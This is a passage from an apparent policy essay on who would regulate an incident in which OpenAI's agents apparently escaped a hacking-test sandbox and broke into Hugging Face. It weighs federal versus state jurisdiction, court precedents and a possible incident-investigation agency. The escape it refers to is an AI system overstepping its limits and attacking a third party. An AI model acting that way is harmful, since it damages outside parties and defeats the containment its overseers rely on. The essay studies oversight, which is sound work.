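If each level of government had exclusive control of its category, though, neither might have authority over the attack, depending on how lawmakers defined the categories. The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, so a federal body limited to actual catastrophes might decline the case. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test, so a state limited to consumer harm might be able to sue only over the safety claims, not the break-in.

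| Dividing line | Who would handle the attack | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI (federal) or using it (states) | Washington | Statements to customers about testing concern both |
| Catastrophic risk (federal) or consumer harm (states) | Possibly nobody | Near misses may count as neither |
| Technical standards (federal) or general law (states) | Both, on different questions | They must share evidence and avoid conflicting orders |

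The first line is closest to the governors' proposal. It is fairly clear, but it would make unsafe testing the responsibility of the level of government that currently has no testing rules. It could also weaken California's deception claim if a court treated any case about testing as a case about development.

The third line is probably the best. A federal body would set the standard for how securely developers must contain agents during hacking tests and check that they meet it. States would enforce the laws that apply to every business, including those against deceiving customers and endangering the public. After the July attack, the federal body would have checked whether the sandbox met the standard, leaving California to ask whether OpenAI had told the truth about it.

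Some overlap would remain. If OpenAI had met the federal standard and its agents escaped anyway, Congress would have to say whether a state could still call the test unreasonable. Congress has answered differently for different products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient could not sue under state law over the design of a federally approved catheter, because Congress had barred states from adding requirements for medical devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld an award for inadequate warnings to a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection, even though regulators had approved the drug's label. It noted that regulators had limited resources and that lawsuits could uncover unknown dangers. Frontier models resemble the drug in that respect, because even their developers discover some dangerous abilities only after testing begins.

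### Courts or a specialist agency?

Courts are good at finding out what happened, because discovery opens a company's records and each side has an incentive to attack the other's evidence. Judges are also better protected from political pressure than the staff of a small Commerce Department office. The main weaknesses of courts are that they act late, see one company at a time and know little about AI before the case begins. A judge could rule sensibly on OpenAI's July sandbox without knowing whether Google's is better.

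An agency could compare developers, collect reports of near misses and change its standards as models improve. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks, independent checks on compliance, and federal access to information about models that companies use internally (ARI 2026). Access to that information would matter most for an incident like July's. The Commerce Department's center is known mainly for testing what models can do, and there is no public sign that it inspects how well developers contain them.

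Expertise would be a problem for any agency. Butler questioned whether existing federal agencies have enough of it, and Schruers said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Townhall quotes a social media post saying that four of the governors behind the November principles do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it. Hiring experts is also difficult because people who understand frontier models often come from the companies that build them. The Commerce Department's center hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director, and he was out after four days. White House officials were concerned about his links to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware.

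Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. From 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks join a voluntary supervision program that relied heavily on the banks' own risk models. But the commission ended the program during the 2008 financial crisis, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work". An AI agency that needed companies' consent to test their models would have the same weakness.

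Aviation is a more useful example of how to investigate incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not write the rules for airlines or fine them, and Congress has barred the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits. Companies therefore have less reason to fear its conclusions. A similar board for AI could have chosen which weeks of OpenAI's records to examine, which the outside investigators could not do. California could still have gathered its own evidence for its lawsuit.

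A specialist agency with legal powers would judge technical practice better than courts, though courts would still be better at deciding whether a company lied, broke a promise or owes money. No such agency exists, and the one federal center with relevant skills cannot compel a company to do anything. Until Congress creates something stronger, a court advised by independent experts is the more reliable option, despite its delays.

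The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that federal proposals rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and could take years to develop. Congress could avoid a gap between preemption and working federal rules by leaving state powers in place until the federal agency has staff, standards and the authority to enforce them.
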